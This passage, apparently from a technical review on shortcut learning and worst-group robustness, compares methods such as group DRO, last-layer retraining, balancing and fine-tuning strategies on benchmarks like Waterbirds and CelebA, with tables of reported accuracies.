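On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%, while the networks large enough to fit all the training data were below 40%. On Waterbirds, the models were linear classifiers trained on randomly generated combinations of fixed image features. Their worst-group accuracy was highest, at 73.4%, with 90 combinations, and classifiers that fitted all the training data reached at most 57.6%. Average accuracy improved with size on both datasets, so among these models worst-group accuracy clearly tended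 to fall as average accuracy rose.

Sagawa and colleagues explain the result by the number of examples that a model has to memorise. As an invented example, take 1,000 training images, of which 950 follow the shortcut and 50 contradict it. Suppose the core feature is noisy and points to the wrong label in 16% of the images in every group. A large model can fit all the data in either of two ways:

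- It can use the core feature and memorise the 160 images where that feature is wrong.
- It can use the shortcut and memorise the 50 images that contradict it.

Memorising images requires larger weights, and training tends to find the solution with the smallest weights, so a large model uses the shortcut and memorises only the 50 minority images. It fits those images perfectly in training but misclassifies new minority images. A small model can't memorise 50 images, so if the minority counts as much as the majority in the loss, relying on the shortcut gives a high loss and the model has to use the core feature.

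Upweighting doesn't help the large model because the model can reduce the loss on every example to almost zero, and multiplying such a small loss by a large weight changes little. When a linear classifier can separate the training data, training it without regularisation leads to the same max-margin solution with or without the weights.

Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear model with one core feature, one spurious feature and many noise features that it can use to memorise examples. If at least 99.95% of the examples follow a sufficiently clean spurious feature, and there are enough noise features, the worst-group error is at least two thirds. In a comparable case with no noise features and unlimited data, it is below one quarter. The proof assumes a much more extreme imbalance than Waterbirds has, but the same effect appears in simulations with a majority of 90%. In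 the simulations, larger models did worse on the minority only if the majority was large enough and the spurious feature was informative enough relative to the core feature. When the groups were equal in size, the larger models had the best worst-group accuracy.

That suggests a different remedy, which is to discard majority examples until all groups are the same size. In the invented example, this leaves 50 images of each kind. The core feature now requires the model to memorise 16 images and the shortcut still requires 50, so the core feature wins. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues kept only 3.4% of the training data and obtained these results:

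| Training on CelebA | Model | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Large | 95.4% | Below 50% |
| Small groups upweighted | Small | 88.7% | 74.4% |
| Groups cut to equal size | Large | 88.9% | 84.9% |

The large model trained on equal groups beats the small one on both measures, so a larger model does not make a trade-off inevitable. The first and last rows still show one, with a gain of at least 35 points in worst-group accuracy and a loss of 6.5 points in average accuracy. This may be partly due to the small amount of data, and Sagawa and colleagues call for methods that use the full dataset without causing large models to memorise minority examples.

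### When larger models help

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) reached a more favourable conclusion about size in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*. They varied the depth and width of several kinds of network, using ordinary training (ERM) without group labels, on four tasks from Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. Larger networks never did clearly worse on the worst group. Among pretrained networks, size made little difference on CelebA but helped on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, a ResNet-152 had about 18% less worst-group error than a ResNet-18. Size made no difference to networks trained from scratch.

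This is compatible with the results of Sagawa and colleagues, who also tried ordinary training and found poor worst-group accuracy at every model size. Worst-group accuracy declines with size only after upweighting, which gives small models an advantage that large ones don't share. With ordinary training, small models also have low worst-group accuracy, so it has less room to fall as size increases. Pham and colleagues' models were far from robust, with a reported worst-group accuracy of 39.5% on Waterbirds under ordinary training, compared with 84.6% for group DRO in the paper that introduced the dataset.

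*How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022), a theoretical study, also finds that under ordinary training, larger models generally perform better, or at least no worse, on minority groups. But its main result is for regression, and its classification model behaves differently.

Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, found that large networks trained in the ordinary way still represent the groups distinctly in their internal features, and that the bias towards the larger groups arises in the final classification layer. They corrected it after training, either by retraining that layer or by using a different decision threshold for each value of the spurious feature. With these corrections, larger models could have better worst-group accuracy than smaller ones. To use the thresholds, a developer must know the spurious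 feature of each new input, such as whether a bird is on land or water.

In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) make the most direct attempt to reconcile these findings. They fine-tuned pretrained networks with between 3.4 million and 101 million parameters and balanced the classes rather than the groups, which requires no labels for the spurious feature. Larger models generally had better worst-group accuracy if the balancing method suited the dataset. With no balancing or an unsuitable method, increasing model size either made no difference or lowered worst-group accuracy. When they repeated Pham and colleagues' ResNet experiments with class balancing, the benefit of size on Waterbirds became much larger. On CelebA, balancing raised worst-group accuracy at every size but left the trend unchanged.

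*Group Robustness Under the Microscope* (Zhang, 2025), a thesis by one of LaBonte's co-authors, reports that worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 69.2% with 3.4 million parameters to 81.1% with 88 million when the classes were suitably balanced. Without balancing, increasing model size could lower robustness by more than 10%.

The best choice of balancing method depends on which classes contain the small groups. One method discards examples from the larger class until the classes are equal in size. In Waterbirds, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.31 to 1, and about 184 landbirds are on water. Balancing the classes leaves only about 56 of those, so the method harms that group. In CelebA, the only small group is blond men, who belong to the smaller class, so discarding images from the larger class increases their share.

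Another method keeps all the data and shows the model examples from the smaller class more often. With this method, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments improved at first and then collapsed as training continued. LaBonte and colleagues believe that the models overfitted to the few minority examples they saw repeatedly. The best method on Waterbirds and CivilComments combined the two, discarding part of the larger class and then sampling the classes equally.

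These experiments don't fully separate the effects of pretraining and balancing, because LaBonte and colleagues used only pretrained networks, while Sagawa and colleagues trained their CelebA networks from scratch. Still, no study here found that size alone lowers worst-group accuracy. Accuracy fell when a training method gave extra weight to small groups that a large model could memorise, or when the classes were unbalanced.

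### Robustness gained and lost during fine-tuning

The collapse that LaBonte and colleagues observed depends on training time, and well-timed early stopping seemed to prevent it. They trained on CelebA for about three times as many steps as usual, so a developer using ordinary settings might see a smaller decline. Teney and colleagues also found that OOD accuracy on Camelyon17 fell as they trained the final layer for longer.

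Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) report a similar-looking result in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, but it concerns effective robustness, which is how far a model's OOD accuracy lies above the usual line relating it to ID accuracy. They measured this after every epoch of fine-tuning. Pretrained networks rose above the line, peaked partway through and then returned towards it. By the end of fine-tuning on ImageNet, they had lost all of their advantage on ImageNetV2 but kept some on ObjectNet and on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions. Networks trained from scratch never rose significantly above the line.

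ID and OOD accuracy both kept rising as effective robustness fell. The line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted for ImageNetV2 predicts 57.2% for a model with 70% on ImageNet and 75.2% for one with 85%. If a network scores 70% on ImageNet and 61% on ImageNetV2 midway through fine-tuning, then 85% and 75.2% at the end, its effective robustness falls from 3.8 points to zero while its OOD accuracy rises by 14.2 points. Stopping when effective robustness peaked would give a model that is less accurate on both datasets.

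Models at the peak have learned something that standard models haven't. One of them correctly classified 237 ImageNet images, about 10% of those that every standard model in the comparison got wrong. This result violates Mania and Sra's condition that stronger models get right nearly everything that weaker ones do. If a developer could keep this ability while raising ID accuracy, the final model would be above the line.

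Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to preserve effective robustness during fine-tuning, without success. In one, they mixed pretraining images into the fine-tuning data to preserve what the network had learned from them. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 then kept an ImageNet accuracy of 63% instead of falling to 39%, but its effective robustness was no higher.

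### How fine-tuning distorts pretrained features

Fine-tuning can also reduce OOD accuracy itself compared with linear probing, which keeps the pretrained features fixed and trains only a new final layer. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared the two on ten shifts, including shifts from ImageNet to sketches and between satellite images of different regions. They also tested training the final layer first and then fine-tuning the whole network.

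| Method | Average ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 83% | 66% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85% | 59% |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | About 86% | About 69% |

The first two rows show an inverse pattern between two common methods. Kumar and colleagues attribute it to the new final layer, which usually starts with random weights. Training adjusts this layer and the features below it at the same time to reduce error on the training data. But it changes the features only in the directions in which the training data vary, so features for unfamiliar inputs stay closer to their old values. The final layer then fits the changed features and is wrong for those of unfamiliar inputs.

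In a small example, the correct output is x₁ + x₂, and pretraining has already learned this sum as a feature. In all the fine-tuning data, x₂ is zero. Linear probing keeps the feature fixed, learns a weight of 1 for it and is correct on every input. Full fine-tuning starts with that weight at zero and adjusts it together with the feature. With very small steps, the weight ends at 0.786 and the feature becomes 1.272x₁ + x₂. Their product, x₁ + 0.786x₂, is correct on the training data but 21% too low when only x₂ is nonzero.

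If the weight starts at 1, there is no error to correct and the feature doesn't change. Kumar and colleagues therefore train the final layer first, then fine-tune the whole model. In their experiments, this combined method changed the features 10 to 100 times less than ordinary fine-tuning. It also had higher ID and OOD accuracy than both full fine-tuning and linear probing, so the inverse pattern between those two methods was not a trade-off at the frontier. When the features were good and the shift was large, full fine-tuning did not match the OOD accuracy of linear probing at any point in training, so stopping it early could not replace the combined method.

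Neither the example nor the general explanation involves a spurious feature, so a model can lose OOD accuracy in fine-tuning without having learned a shortcut. If one method has higher in-distribution accuracy but lower OOD accuracy than another, that alone is not evidence that its model relies on a shortcut.

The ranking of linear probing and full fine-tuning also varies. Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning did better OOD when the pretrained features were weaker or the shift was small, as between CIFAR-10 and its near-copy CIFAR-10.1. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven fine-tuning strategies on six training domains and reversed Kumar and colleagues' overall ranking. Linear probing had the lowest OOD robustness, at 61%, and full fine-tuning the highest, at 73%. Differences in the features or shifts might explain the disagreement, but the two studies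 did not test the same cases.

### Large learning rates

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* reports that higher rates made models rely less on spurious features across various architectures and datasets, including Waterbirds, CelebA and several altered versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. In these tests, higher rates compared favourably with other training settings and forms of regularisation.

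The proposed explanation is that confident mistakes on examples that contradict the shortcut can force the model to learn another feature. With the usual loss, an example's pull on the model's score is proportional to one minus the probability that the model gives the correct label. Suppose there are two classes, the model follows the shortcut and 2.5% of the training images contradict it, as in the study's version of Colored MNIST. If the model gives the shortcut's answer a probability of 60%, the images that follow the shortcut have 26 times as much total pull as those that contradict it. If the probability is 99%, the contradicting images have about 2.5 times as much total pull as the rest.

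Earlier research had found that large learning rates also improve accuracy on standard classification tasks. The study links part of this benefit to rare or hidden spurious correlations in ordinary image datasets, where a shortcut such as the background causes errors even on ID test images. If that is right, reducing reliance on such shortcuts raises both ID accuracy and robustness.

But the study focuses on tasks where the core feature determines the label perfectly, so there is no trade-off at the frontier. Its results don't show that a large learning rate would avoid a loss where the core feature is weak, as in the two-feature model, or where many labels are wrong.

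## Does removing spurious features cost accuracy?

A developer who knows that a model uses a shortcut can reduce the model's reliance on it and directly measure the effect on accuracy. On the standard benchmarks, correction methods typically lower average accuracy by one to five points and raise worst-group accuracy by much more. How much of that loss is unavoidable depends on the core features, the amount of data and the method.

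### Group DRO and last-layer retraining

Sagawa and colleagues introduced group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) in the same paper as Waterbirds. It changes what training tries to minimise:

- ordinary training (ERM) minimises Σ α_g L_g, the average loss over all groups
- group DRO minimises max L_g, the loss of the worst group

Here L_g is the average loss on group g, and α_g is that group's share of the training data. In the invented Waterbirds example, group DRO would select classifier B, although A is more accurate on average. During training, the method assigns each group a weight and raises it for groups with a high loss. It needs a group label for every training example, which for Waterbirds means recording the background as well as the bird.

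Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed a cheaper method called deep feature reweighting (DFR). DFR changes only the final layer, which turns the network's features into class scores:

1. Train the whole network with ERM, without group labels.
2. Discard the final layer and keep the rest fixed.
3. Build a small balanced dataset from held-out examples, by keeping all of the smallest group and drawing equally many examples from each other group.
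4. Train a new final layer on the features of these examples.

Kirichenko and colleagues repeat the last two steps with ten balanced samples and average the resulting weights. They also add a penalty that sets many weights to zero, so the new layer can leave out unneeded features. Only the held-out examples need group labels.

### The price on four benchmarks

Kirichenko and colleagues compared the methods on two image datasets and two text datasets. In the text datasets, the spurious features are negation words (MultiNLI) and mentions of, for example, women, Muslims or black people (CivilComments). The averages weight each group by its share of the training data, so they measure in-distribution (ID) accuracy.

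| Dataset | ERM: average | Worst group | Group DRO: average | Worst group | DFR: average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 98.1% | 74.9% | 93.5% | 91.4% | 94.2% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 95.3% | 46.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% | 91.3% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 65.9% | 81.4% | 77.7% | 82.1% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 92.1% | 55.6% | 88.9% | 69.9% | 87.2% | 70.1% |

Both methods lowered average accuracy on every dataset, by 0.7 to 4.9 points, and raised worst-group accuracy by 9 to 42 points. The largest gain was on CelebA, where the smallest group, blond men, makes up about 1% of the images. A 42-point gain on 1% of the images adds only about 0.4 points to the average. Since group DRO lowered the average by 2.4 points, accuracy on the other 99% must have fallen by nearly three points.

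The loss in average accuracy for a given gain in worst-group accuracy varies. On CivilComments, JTT, which gives extra weight to examples an earlier model got wrong, reached 69.3% accuracy in the worst group and 91.1% on average. Its worst-group gain was almost as large as those of group DRO and DFR, but it lost only one point of average accuracy. Researchers usually choose these methods' settings by worst-group accuracy, so other settings might lose less average accuracy for a slightly smaller gain.

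The measured loss in average accuracy also depends on how researchers tune ERM. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, trained more than 5,000 models and chose every method's settings by worst-group accuracy. Their ERM models on CelebA scored 83.4% on average and 78.7% in the worst group, compared with 95.3% and 46.9% in the table above. All eight correction methods they tested had higher average accuracy than this version of ERM, so this comparison shows no loss. A developer who wants to know how much average accuracy a corrected model loses should compare it with the most accurate ERM model available.

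### Why retraining the last layer works

DFR can succeed only if an ordinary network has already learned the core feature. To test whether it has, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds that varied in how strongly bird and background were correlated. They then tested each network on the usual images and on images of the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst group, usual images | Worst group, grey background |
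|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey background only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained without any birds on unusual backgrounds did badly when the background was misleading. But it recognised birds on grey backgrounds almost as well as a network trained only on such images. It had therefore learned what the birds look like, even though the background often had more influence on its predictions.

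These networks had first trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so they may have learned the core feature there. A second experiment used small networks and artificial images, each with an easy handwritten digit in the top half and a harder picture, such as a coat or a dress, in the bottom half. The label depended on the bottom half. When the digit always matched the label in training, the networks relied on it completely and got 0% accuracy in the worst group. If the bottom half showed a digit or an item of clothing, a new final layer trained on balanced data could still recover it from the networks' features. Recovery was poor only when the bottom half was a photograph of a car or truck and the digit always matched the label. When the digit matched 95% or 99% of the time, recovery worked for those photographs too.

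Most of the benefit of group DRO also seems to come from the weights in the last layer. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) asked whether group DRO improves the features a network learns or only how it weights them. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ERM and 90.6% with group DRO. After the researchers retrained the final layer of both networks using DFR, the scores were 91.1% and 90.0%. Across six datasets, including satellite images and chest X-rays, no correction method beat ERM by more than one or two points once both had a retrained final layer.

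Izmailov and colleagues also found that, across architectures and kinds of pretraining, worst-group accuracy after DFR rose linearly with the original network's ID accuracy. The more accurate networks had learned better core features, even on datasets with a strong shortcut. With ConvNeXt, a large modern network, ordinary training followed by DFR reached 97% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA.

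On Waterbirds, ConvNeXt with DFR scored at least 97% on average, because average accuracy can't be lower than worst-group accuracy. The older ResNet-50 trained with ERM averaged 98.1%. Switching from that network to ConvNeXt with DFR would lower average accuracy by at most about one point and raise worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points. ConvNeXt trained with ERM alone may average higher than either, but it can't exceed 100%, so DFR lowered its average accuracy by at most three points.

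On ImageNet, retraining the last layer has a smaller effect. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the final layer of a ResNet-50 on a mixture of ordinary photographs and stylised images without the usual textures. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.0% to 74.5%, while accuracy on artistic renditions rose from 23.8% to 27.2%. When shape and texture disagreed, the share of decisions based on shape rose from 21% to 31%. Training the whole network on stylised images alone raised this share to 81% but lowered ImageNet accuracy to 60.3%.

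Another ResNet-50 in the same comparison was trained on both kinds of image and then again on ordinary photographs. It was more accurate than the standard network on every test, scoring 76.8% on ImageNet and 25.6% on the renditions. But it used shape in only 20.5% of the conflicting cases, slightly less often than the standard network. So a model can become more robust to one shift without relying less on the shortcut that researchers blame for its failures.

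### Losing accuracy when the core features are sufficient

If the core features leave some uncertainty about the label, removing a useful spurious feature has to lower ID accuracy. In the two-feature model, the drop was eight points. Khani and Liang show that removal can also lower accuracy when the core features determine the label completely, because the model can't learn how to use all of them from a limited training set.

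Their simplest example is a regression with two core features, z₁ and z₂. The correct output is always 2z₁ + 2z₂. The spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂, where α is some fixed number. There is only one training example, with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s is 1 and the correct output is 2. Training picks the smallest weights that fit this example, as measured by the sum of their squares:

- The core model can't use s. It gives z₁ a weight of 2 and z₂ a weight of 0, because the example contains no information about z₂.
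- The full model gives z₁ and s a weight of 1 each. This also fits the example, and the sum of squares is 2 instead of 4.

Since s contains αz₂, the full model in effect predicts 2z₁ + αz₂, while the core model gives z₂ a weight of 0. Using s therefore helps if α is closer than 0 to the correct weight of 2. For a new input where both core features equal 1, the correct output is 4 and the core model predicts 2. The full model predicts 3.5 if α = 1.5, but only 1 if α = −1, in which case removing s would help.

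Adding a third core feature shows why some groups lose accuracy and others gain it. Suppose the correct output is 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, the spurious feature is z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, and the only training example has just z₁ nonzero. The full model then predicts 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, and the core model again predicts 2z₁.

| New input (z₁, z₂, z₃) | Correct output | Full model | Core model |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 4 | 4 | 2 |
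| (1, 0, 1) | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Removing the spurious feature lowers accuracy for people who differ mainly in z₂ and raises it for those who differ mainly in z₃. Khani and Liang prove a general condition for the linear case. Roughly, removal lowers accuracy when the spurious feature is related to the target in the same way in the directions the training data covers and in those it doesn't, provided the full model doesn't overshoot. Even when a balanced dataset makes the spurious feature independent of the target, either the full model or the core model can be better, depending on the dataset.

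These comparisons assume that s keeps its usual relation to the core features. If s can change freely within its possible range while everything else stays the same, the full model's worst-case error is always larger.

Khani and Liang then trained small neural networks on 1,000 celebrity photographs to predict whether someone was wearing lipstick. The spurious feature was whether the person wore earrings.

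| Group | Share of photographs | Full model | Core model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the information about earrings lowered average accuracy by one point. Accuracy fell for the two groups that fit the stereotype and rose for the two that contradict it, with the smallest group gaining 26 points. This trade-off is worthwhile for a developer who cares about the worst-performing group.

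Removal can also harm a vulnerable group. In an experiment on toxic comments, Khani and Liang replaced identity terms with a neutral token. Accuracy on toxic comments containing the word "gay" fell by 40 points, while accuracy on harmless comments with the word rose by 19. Without the identity terms, the model wrongly flags fewer comments that mention gay people but misses more of the abuse aimed at them. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, because a remark can be toxic about one group and harmless about another. Khani and Liang also found biased labels in the data, such as a toxic label on a statement that a user is gay, so some of the measured accuracy came from matching bad labels.

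Removing spurious features reduces accuracy less when there is more training data. In a test with pairs of handwritten digits, the accuracy gap between the full and core models shrank as the training set grew. The linear example explains why, since a larger training set leaves fewer directions unseen.

Unlabelled data can also help. In robust self-training, the full model first labels a large set of new examples. A second model, which can't use the spurious feature, then learns from both the original labels and these new ones. In the linear example with enough unlabelled data, the second model learns 2z₁ + αz₂, so it makes the same predictions as the full model without s. On the celebrity photographs, self-training raised average accuracy from the core model's 82.5% to 83.2%, recovering most of the percentage point lost by removing the spurious feature. Accuracy on the earrings-only group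 was 58.7%, which kept nearly all of the core model's gain there. Self-training brought no large improvement on the toxic comments.

Developers also have to watch for other shortcuts, because removing one spurious feature can increase a model's weight on another, as Khani and Liang prove. When they removed hair colour from a lipstick detector that also used earrings, accuracy on the earrings-only group fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. Li and colleagues found a similar effect on UrbanCars.

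### Keeping only the causal features

If nobody has identified the spurious features, a developer might keep only the features that cause the outcome, on the theory that causal relations are more stable. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this on 16 tabular prediction tasks covering health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they selected the features that plausibly influence the outcome and compared models restricted to those features with models that used every available feature.

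In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt found that models using all the features were always more accurate, both in and out of distribution, than models using a restricted set. Restricting the features also didn't reduce the drop in accuracy from in-distribution to out-of-distribution data. Algorithms for discovering causal features from data either failed to run or chose features that did no better. Nastl and Hardt also checked that misclassifying a few features would not change their conclusions.

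Removing features made the models less accurate on both kinds of data, so these results don't show a trade-off. Accuracy probably fell because many non-causal features are stable. For example, taking insulin doesn't cause diabetes, but it indicates diabetes in every state and hospital, so insulin use is a core feature by the definition used here.

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) objects to the choice of features on similar grounds. Several of the causal features related to the outcome differently in different domains, and Nastl and Hardt had not checked for this before including them. Some of the non-causal features were stable. On this view, the experiments show that the usual assumptions behind causal generalisation fail on these datasets, but do not test how causal predictors perform when those assumptions hold.

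The objection limits what the study shows about spurious features, since the researchers sorted features by cause and effect instead of by stability. It doesn't undermine the practical advice, because developers who apply the causal rule will usually have the same kind of data and the same difficulty judging which relations are stable. Following the rule would have reduced their accuracy in all 16 tasks.

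### More classes and groups

Most benchmarks have two classes and four groups, but Joshi and colleagues built larger ones. SpuCoAnimals has four animal classes and eight groups. SpuCoSun has four scene classes and 16 groups, with an object such as a watermelon or a golf ball as the spurious feature. The object matches the scene in 98.5% of the training images. The table gives average and worst-group accuracy for ERM and for group balancing, which trains on the groups in equal proportions.

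| Dataset | Classes, groups | ERM: average | Worst group | Balanced: average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2, 4 | 97.8% | 80.1% | 95.5% | 88.1% |
| UrbanCars | 2, 8 | 96.4% | 56.8% | 92.8% | 82.7% |
| SpuCoAnimals | 4, 8 | 75.8% | 39.0% | 79.1% | 69.9% |
| SpuCoSun | 4, 16 | 96.0% | 29.3% | 79.1% | 69.9% |

Correcting for spurious features lowers average accuracy on SpuCoSun by about 17 points, far more than on the older benchmarks, and every correction method lost at least 7 points. The remaining gap between average and worst-group accuracy also grows with the number of groups. Averaged over all the methods, it was at most 5 points with four groups, nearly 10 with eight and 18 with sixteen.

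Joshi and colleagues conclude that improving worst-group accuracy while keeping average accuracy high gets harder with more classes. They report that the two accuracies are almost uncorrelated across methods on UrbanCars but strongly negatively correlated on the datasets with four classes. Their explanation is that most methods show the model the same few minority examples many times. If those examples are unusual members of their class, the model learns the class badly, and this matters more when there are more classes.

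The published averages support that conclusion only weakly. Across the eight correction methods, the correlation between average and worst-group accuracy is about −0.4 on SpuCoAnimals and −0.65 on SpuCoSun. Both correlations become positive without JTT, which has the highest average accuracy and the lowest worst-group accuracy of the eight. On SpuCoAnimals, six of the eight methods improved on ERM in both average and worst-group accuracy.

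Removing spurious features does greatly reduce accuracy on SpuCoSun, but the number of classes may not be the cause. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change the number of classes or groups without changing other properties of the data. The shortcut in SpuCoSun is stronger than in SpuCoAnimals, and ERM can reach 96% accuracy by relying on it. The scenes also seem hard to classify, since no correction method exceeded 70% accuracy in the worst group. In theory, removing a strong shortcut when the core feature is weak greatly reduces accuracy even with only two classes.

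### Training against attacks

As described earlier, Moayeri and colleagues found that training against adversarial attacks makes models rely more on spurious features, which force the attacker to spread a limited change across more features. Suppose, for example, that a core feature and a spurious feature nearly always have the same value, and that the attacker can change the input by a total distance of ε. The attack can then change a linear model's score by up to ε times the length of its weight vector. With a weight of 1 on the core feature alone, the maximum change is ε. With a weight of 0.5 on each feature, the model makes almost the same predictions, but the maximum change is only 0.71ε. Training against this attacker therefore favours using both features.

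If the attacker can instead change every feature by up to ε, the damage is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. That sum is 1 in both cases, so sharing the weight doesn't help. Sharing does help if the spurious feature has larger values, because a smaller weight then has the same effect on the prediction.

When the background in ImageNet-9 images became uninformative, nine of the ten networks trained against the first kind of attacker and five of the ten trained against the second lost more accuracy than ordinary networks. The ResNet-50 trained against the strongest attack of the first kind had a relative accuracy loss of 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

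These models lost ID accuracy and still became more dependent on backgrounds. Results on two other tests suggest that they lose more accuracy when the usual correlation between objects and backgrounds is broken. On ImageNet-C, which adds noise and blur but keeps each object in its usual setting, their accuracy fell in proportion to their ImageNet accuracy. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and places, it fell more than proportionally.

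In another experiment, the researchers tinted CIFAR-10 images so that colour predicted the class. As long as the test images kept this correlation, strengthening it raised accuracy on unattacked images and raised accuracy under attack by up to four times as much. Removing a spurious feature like this one could therefore reduce a model's resistance to attacks as well as its accuracy.

### Keeping both kinds of accuracy

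A developer who has an accurate standard model and a more robust one can combine them in an ensemble, which averages their predictions. *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (2022) argues for this approach.

Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, matters because an overconfident model can dominate when an ensemble averages its models' probabilities. Suppose a photograph shows a landbird on water. The robust model gives "landbird" a probability of 90%, and the standard model gives it 30% because of the water. The average is 60%, so the ensemble is right. If the standard model were overconfident and gave "landbird" only 1%, the average would be 45.5% and the ensemble would be wrong. The standard model's use of the background helps in distribution, because it can decide the answer when a bird is half hidden and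 the robust model's prediction is uncertain.

An ensemble still uses the spurious feature, so it works best when the correlation weakens without reversing. In the two-feature model, averaging the calibrated scores of the equal-weights rule and the core-only rule gives a weight of 1 to the core feature and 0.5 to the spurious one. When the spurious signal is half as strong, this combination is more accurate on the new data than either rule alone. When the signal reverses, its accuracy is 67.3%, compared with 84.1% for the core-only rule.

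A different approach is to whiten the features before training the final layer, which means transforming them so that they all have the same variance and are uncorrelated with each other. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, observe that training is biased toward small weights. A feature that varies a lot needs only a small weight to affect the prediction, so the trained layer relies on it more, even if it is less reliable. Whitening requires no group labels and no knowledge of the spurious feature.

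On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points. It also helped on CelebA but made no significant difference on MultiNLI, possibly because negation words are not an especially simple feature and are sometimes needed for the right answer. One simulation had a core feature, a much larger spurious feature that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and many noise features. Holstege and colleagues' large-sample theory implies that after whitening, the core feature has about 46 times as much influence as the spurious one, however large the spurious feature is.

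Whitening also raised the simple average of the group accuracies on both image datasets, so the worst group's gain outweighed any losses in the other groups. But that average gives a group with 1% of the data as much weight as one with 44%. Holstege and colleagues don't report accuracy weighted by the training proportions, so the effect on ID accuracy is unknown. The method also depends on spurious features having a larger variance than core ones. When the core feature varies most, whitening removes an advantage the developer would want to keep.

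### Choosing a method without enough minority examples

In published comparisons, researchers usually assume that developers have plenty of labelled minority examples for choosing a method and its settings. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five correction methods using scarce data, a very strong spurious correlation, and validation data that contained the same correlation as the training data.

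Methods based on explanations of a model's decisions generally did better than group DRO and DFR. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. It makes small changes to an image until the model's prediction changes. Suppose a smile detector's prediction changes when only a watermark is altered. Adding such altered images to the training data, with the correct labels, trains the model not to rely on the watermark.

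The study calls for caution partly because Bender also led the work that introduced the winning method. The comparison may also understate what group DRO can do, because Delzer and Bender applied it to a model that had already learned the shortcut, while developers usually apply it from the start.

The practical problems they describe affect most of the methods. Four of the five need group labels, which are often too expensive to collect by hand. An automated tool for finding the groups had difficulty with complex features and very small minorities. Choosing settings also became unreliable when the validation data had few minority examples. For example, the validation set in the version of Waterbirds that Holstege and colleagues used has only 13 waterbirds on land. Classifying one more of them correctly raises the group's measured accuracy by nearly eight points, more than the average accuracy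 that group DRO or DFR lost on any of the four standard benchmarks.

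## Does pretraining on far more data remove the trade-off?

A developer with too few minority examples can start from a model pretrained on hundreds of millions of web images, which may include plenty of gulls on land. Such pretraining usually raises accuracy on both ordinary and unfamiliar images. But the models still learn shortcuts from their pretraining data, and adapting them to a task can bring back the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

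### What counts as in-distribution?

The best-studied example is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images with captions from the web. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Training makes the lists similar for an image and its caption and dissimilar for mismatched pairs. To classify a photograph, a developer writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and CLIP picks the caption that best matches the image. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the task.

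ImageNet is not CLIP's training distribution, so accuracy on ImageNet is not in-distribution (ID) accuracy in the usual sense. Sketches are not clearly out-of-distribution (OOD) either, since the web contains many of them. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) therefore avoid both terms in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*. They compare accuracy on a reference distribution, which the developer wants to do well on, with accuracy on shifted versions of it. The same ambiguity limited what Salaudeen and colleagues could conclude from testing vision-language models on subsets with an inverse trend.

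### Why CLIP lies above the ImageNet line

CLIP models lose about six points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, half as much as most ImageNet classifiers. A CLIP model with 76% accuracy on ImageNet scores 70% on ImageNetV2, while an ordinary classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 64%. This difference of about six points is CLIP's effective robustness. Earlier methods had achieved almost none on this test.

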